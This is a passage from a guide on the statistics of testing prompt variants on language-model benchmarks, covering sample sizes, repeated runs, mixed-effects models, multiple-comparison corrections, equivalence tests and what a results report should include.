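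$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,V}{D^2}$$

questions, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. The two $z$ values depend on the risks the tester accepts. At the usual 5% significance level they are 1.96 and 0.84 for 80% *power*, which means that the study would detect a real difference of size $D$ four times out of five. Their sum squared is 7.85.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the difference on a question is +1, −1 or 0. It is nonzero only on discordant questions, so if $d$ is their share, $V = d - D^2$. The second term is usually tiny, which leaves

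$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{D^2}.$$

With 10% discordant questions and a target of two points, this is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960. The table gives other cases.

| Discordant questions | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,930 | 980 | 250 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,930 | 980 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. With 50 questions and 10% discordance, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 points, but the largest possible difference is 10 points, which would occur if every discordant question favored the same prompt. A 50-question study therefore can't reach 80% power at that level of discordance.

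The estimate of $d$ is uncertain. If 30 of the 300 trial questions are discordant, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, and at 14% the study would need about 2,750 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that can be used without trial data. For two models with accuracy $A$, the variance of the difference on a question is usually close to $A(1-A)$, or 0.16 at 80% accuracy. Two prompts for one model probably disagree less often than two models do, so this rule is likely to overestimate the number of questions needed.

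A factorial study estimates some effects more precisely than others. The next table assumes that any two prompts have 10% discordance and that each prompt's changes are independent of the others'.

| Effect of two points | Variance per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt against one other | $d$ | 1,960 |
| Main effect | $d/4$ | 490 |
| Interaction of two additions | $d$ | 1,960 |
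| Interaction of all three | $4d$ | 7,850 |

The main effect needs fewer questions because each question contributes four comparisons, but it is optimistic to assume that these are independent. If the role changes the answers to the same questions in all four pairs, averaging the pairs adds little precision, and the number needed rises towards 1,960. With 2,200 questions, the publisher can't expect to detect a three-way interaction smaller than about four points, and it should state this in its plan.

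These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one map aren't, because a model that misreads the map may get them all wrong. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as the unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering made the standard error of a model's score 3.05 times as large, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,030 independent questions. Li and colleagues similarly based their intervals on 34 families of scenes rather than their 285 prompts.

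### Why can't repeated runs replace questions?

A prompt comparison has at least two sources of chance. The sample may happen to contain questions that suit one prompt, and the model may happen to answer well on a particular run. If the tester runs each prompt $K$ times on $n$ questions, Miller's formula for the variance of the estimated difference becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

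Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the prompts varies from question to question, and $\sigma^2$ is the random variation between runs, summed over the two prompts. Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both. The table uses invented values of 0.04 for $\omega^2$ and 0.06 for $\sigma^2$.

| Questions | Runs | Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) |
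|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 |

With 5,000 answers, the standard error is 2.8 points if they come from 50 questions and 0.4 points if they come from 5,000. More generally, if the tester collects $B = nK$ answers per prompt, from $n$ questions with $K$ runs each, the variance is $(K\omega^2+\sigma^2)/B$. For a fixed $B$, this grows with $K$ unless $\omega^2$ is zero.

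Repeated runs are still worthwhile when there are no more questions to add. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

Wang found that, across many tests and pairs of models, random variation between answers to the same question was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models on the same questions and averaging many answers to each lowered the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The gain should be smaller for two prompts run on one model at temperature zero, because their answers vary much less at random.

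The value of extra runs also depends on the task. NIST compared two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results on individual questions were more consistent for word problems about small tables than for judging whether logical statements were valid, so repeated runs would help more on the logic task.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to remove random variation. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The publisher should test at the temperature it will use.

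The wordings a study tests are also a sample, drawn from all the wordings it could have used. If the effect of "please" varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the study uses $W$ wordings, the variance of the estimated effect includes a term $\tau^2/W$ that adding questions or runs does not reduce. If $\tau$ is one point, a study with a single wording has an uncertainty of one point even with a million questions. Using five wordings reduces this to 0.45 points.

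### Testing the differences

For two prompts, McNemar's exact test on the discordant questions is enough. For all eight together, the publisher can fit a mixed-effects model, as Zheng and colleagues did for roles. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and each $x$ is 1 when that addition is in the prompt, then for question $j$ in wording version $v$,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0+\beta_R x_R+\beta_C x_C+\beta_P x_P+\text{interactions}+q_j+w_v .$$

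The interactions are the products of the $x$ terms, each with its own coefficient. The terms $q_j$ and $w_v$ are *random effects*, which means the statistical model treats these questions and wordings as samples from larger populations. NIST used models of this kind, with questions as the random effect, to analyze 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

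The formula lets questions differ in difficulty but assumes that "please" shifts the log-odds equally on all of them. Evidence from single questions suggests that the shift varies, so the formula should also let each addition's effect vary by question and by wording. Otherwise its intervals will be too narrow. Five wordings give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between wordings.

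Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. An addition that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on hard questions and from 90% to 93.3% on easy ones has the same effect on log-odds, but the gain is 10 percentage points on the hard questions and 3.3 on the easy ones. The publisher cares about the number of correct answers, so it should plan to report percentage points.

A simpler method, used by Cai and colleagues for tone, is to average the effect across questions, which gives results directly in points. Suppose the standard error of that average is 0.4 points for each of the three main effects.

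The study has seven possible effects, which are three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1-0.95^7$, or 30%. The publisher can limit this by naming the three main effects as its primary comparisons and using Holm's correction:

1. Sort the three p-values from smallest to largest.
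2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05.
3. Stop at the first one that is above its limit, and treat it and all the later ones as not significant.

The clarifying statement's 4.5-point effect is significant, with a p-value far below 0.001. The role's 0.8-point effect has a p-value of 0.046, which would be significant if it were the only test but is above the 0.025 threshold. The effect of "please" is not significant either (p = 0.80). Çelebi and Penczynski used a blunter approach, requiring p < 0.001 for every test. They ran 1,182 combinations of model, task and condition, so testing each once at the 5% level would produce about 59 false positives if there were no real effects.

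To support the claim that "please" has no effect, the publisher needs an *equivalence test*, because a p-value of 0.80 could also come from a study too small to detect an effect. The test involves setting a margin in advance, here two points either way, and testing separately whether the effect is above −2 and whether it is below +2. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval for "please" runs from −0.6 to +0.8, so it passes.

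The role also passes, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.5. It may help slightly, but the study provides good evidence that it helps by less than two points. An equivalence test of two prompts with no true difference needs about $8.56\,d/D^2$ questions for 80% power, where $D$ is now the margin. That is 2,140 questions here, which is why the publisher kept 2,200. With 50 questions, the interval would extend more than seven points on each side, so no result could pass.

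### What the report should contain

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence for reporting every variant. They used 18 models and several prompts to relabel the texts from 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

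At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, this happened for 69.7%. Where human labels did show a difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only one can therefore support almost any conclusion, and readers couldn't detect this from the published result.

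Honest researchers are also at risk, because even with the best models, a randomly chosen combination led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This figure treats the result from human labels as correct, so a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but remained frequent well away from it. Whether the prompt was brief or detailed explained almost none of the variation in errors, so careful wording offers little protection. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering every combination and reporting all the results.

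Official guidance now covers many of the same points. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST's January 2026 draft on running and reporting benchmarks, and the International Network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft. Both the draft and the guide are voluntary. A report on a study of prompt variants should include the following.

| Item | What the publisher should record |
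|---|---|
| Prompts | All 40 prompts and the controls in full, which message each part goes in, and any default system message |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and the limit on reply length |
| Answer extraction | The rule, and the share of unreadable replies under each prompt |
| Variants tried | Every prompt from the tuning stage, with its score and the reason for dropping it |
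| Questions | Source, number, groups of related questions, order of options, and the split between tuning and scoring |
| Analysis | Primary comparisons, margin and correction, and which of these the plan fixed in advance |
| Results per question | Each reply, the answer the program extracted and the mark |

A model's public name isn't enough to identify it, so a study should also report the version and provider. Li and colleagues, for example, give one model's version as "jev-1.13-20260917", which includes a date. The International Network warns that companies serving the same model may run it at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context window, which can affect its capabilities. The guide also recommends that testers record the version of their code and label each log as a debugging, development or final run.

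Limits on reply length can affect some prompts more than others. Manik and Wang capped replies at 256 tokens in their corrected TruthfulQA test. A cap like this may cut off the model's answer when the prompt leads it to explain itself, even if the answer would have fit with a terse prompt.

A study should count unreadable replies separately for each prompt. Manik and Wang found that some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures in mathematics were replies from which their program could not extract a final answer. If 2% of the publisher's replies were unreadable without the role and 0.5% with it, the gap of 1.5 points could account for the role's whole effect. The publisher should then repeat the analysis without any question that had an unreadable reply under either prompt. If it uses a second model to read the replies, it should compare a sample of that model's marks with a person's.

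Publishing the result for each question lets other people check the analysis. With only averages, a reader can't run McNemar's test, cluster related questions or tell whether many answers changed between two prompts with equal scores. Miller also suggests publishing each difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

A poor account of the publisher's results might read:

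> Treating the model as an expert and asking politely raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.4% (p < 0.001), but politeness alone had no significant effect (p = 0.80).

Both accuracy figures are correct, but the prompt that scored 83.4% also contained the clarifying statement, which produced most of the gain. The sentence also compares the bare request with the best of eight prompts, omits the number of questions, and treats a large p-value as proof of no effect. A better account would be:

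> On 2,200 questions not used for tuning, across five wordings, the clarifying statement raised accuracy by 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The role raised it by 0.8 points (0.0 to 1.6), which was not significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons. "Please" changed it by 0.1 points (90% interval −0.6 to 0.8), inside our preregistered margin of two points. The role seemed to help less when the clarifying statement was present (−1.2 points, 95% interval −2.8 to 0.4), but the study was too small to confirm this.
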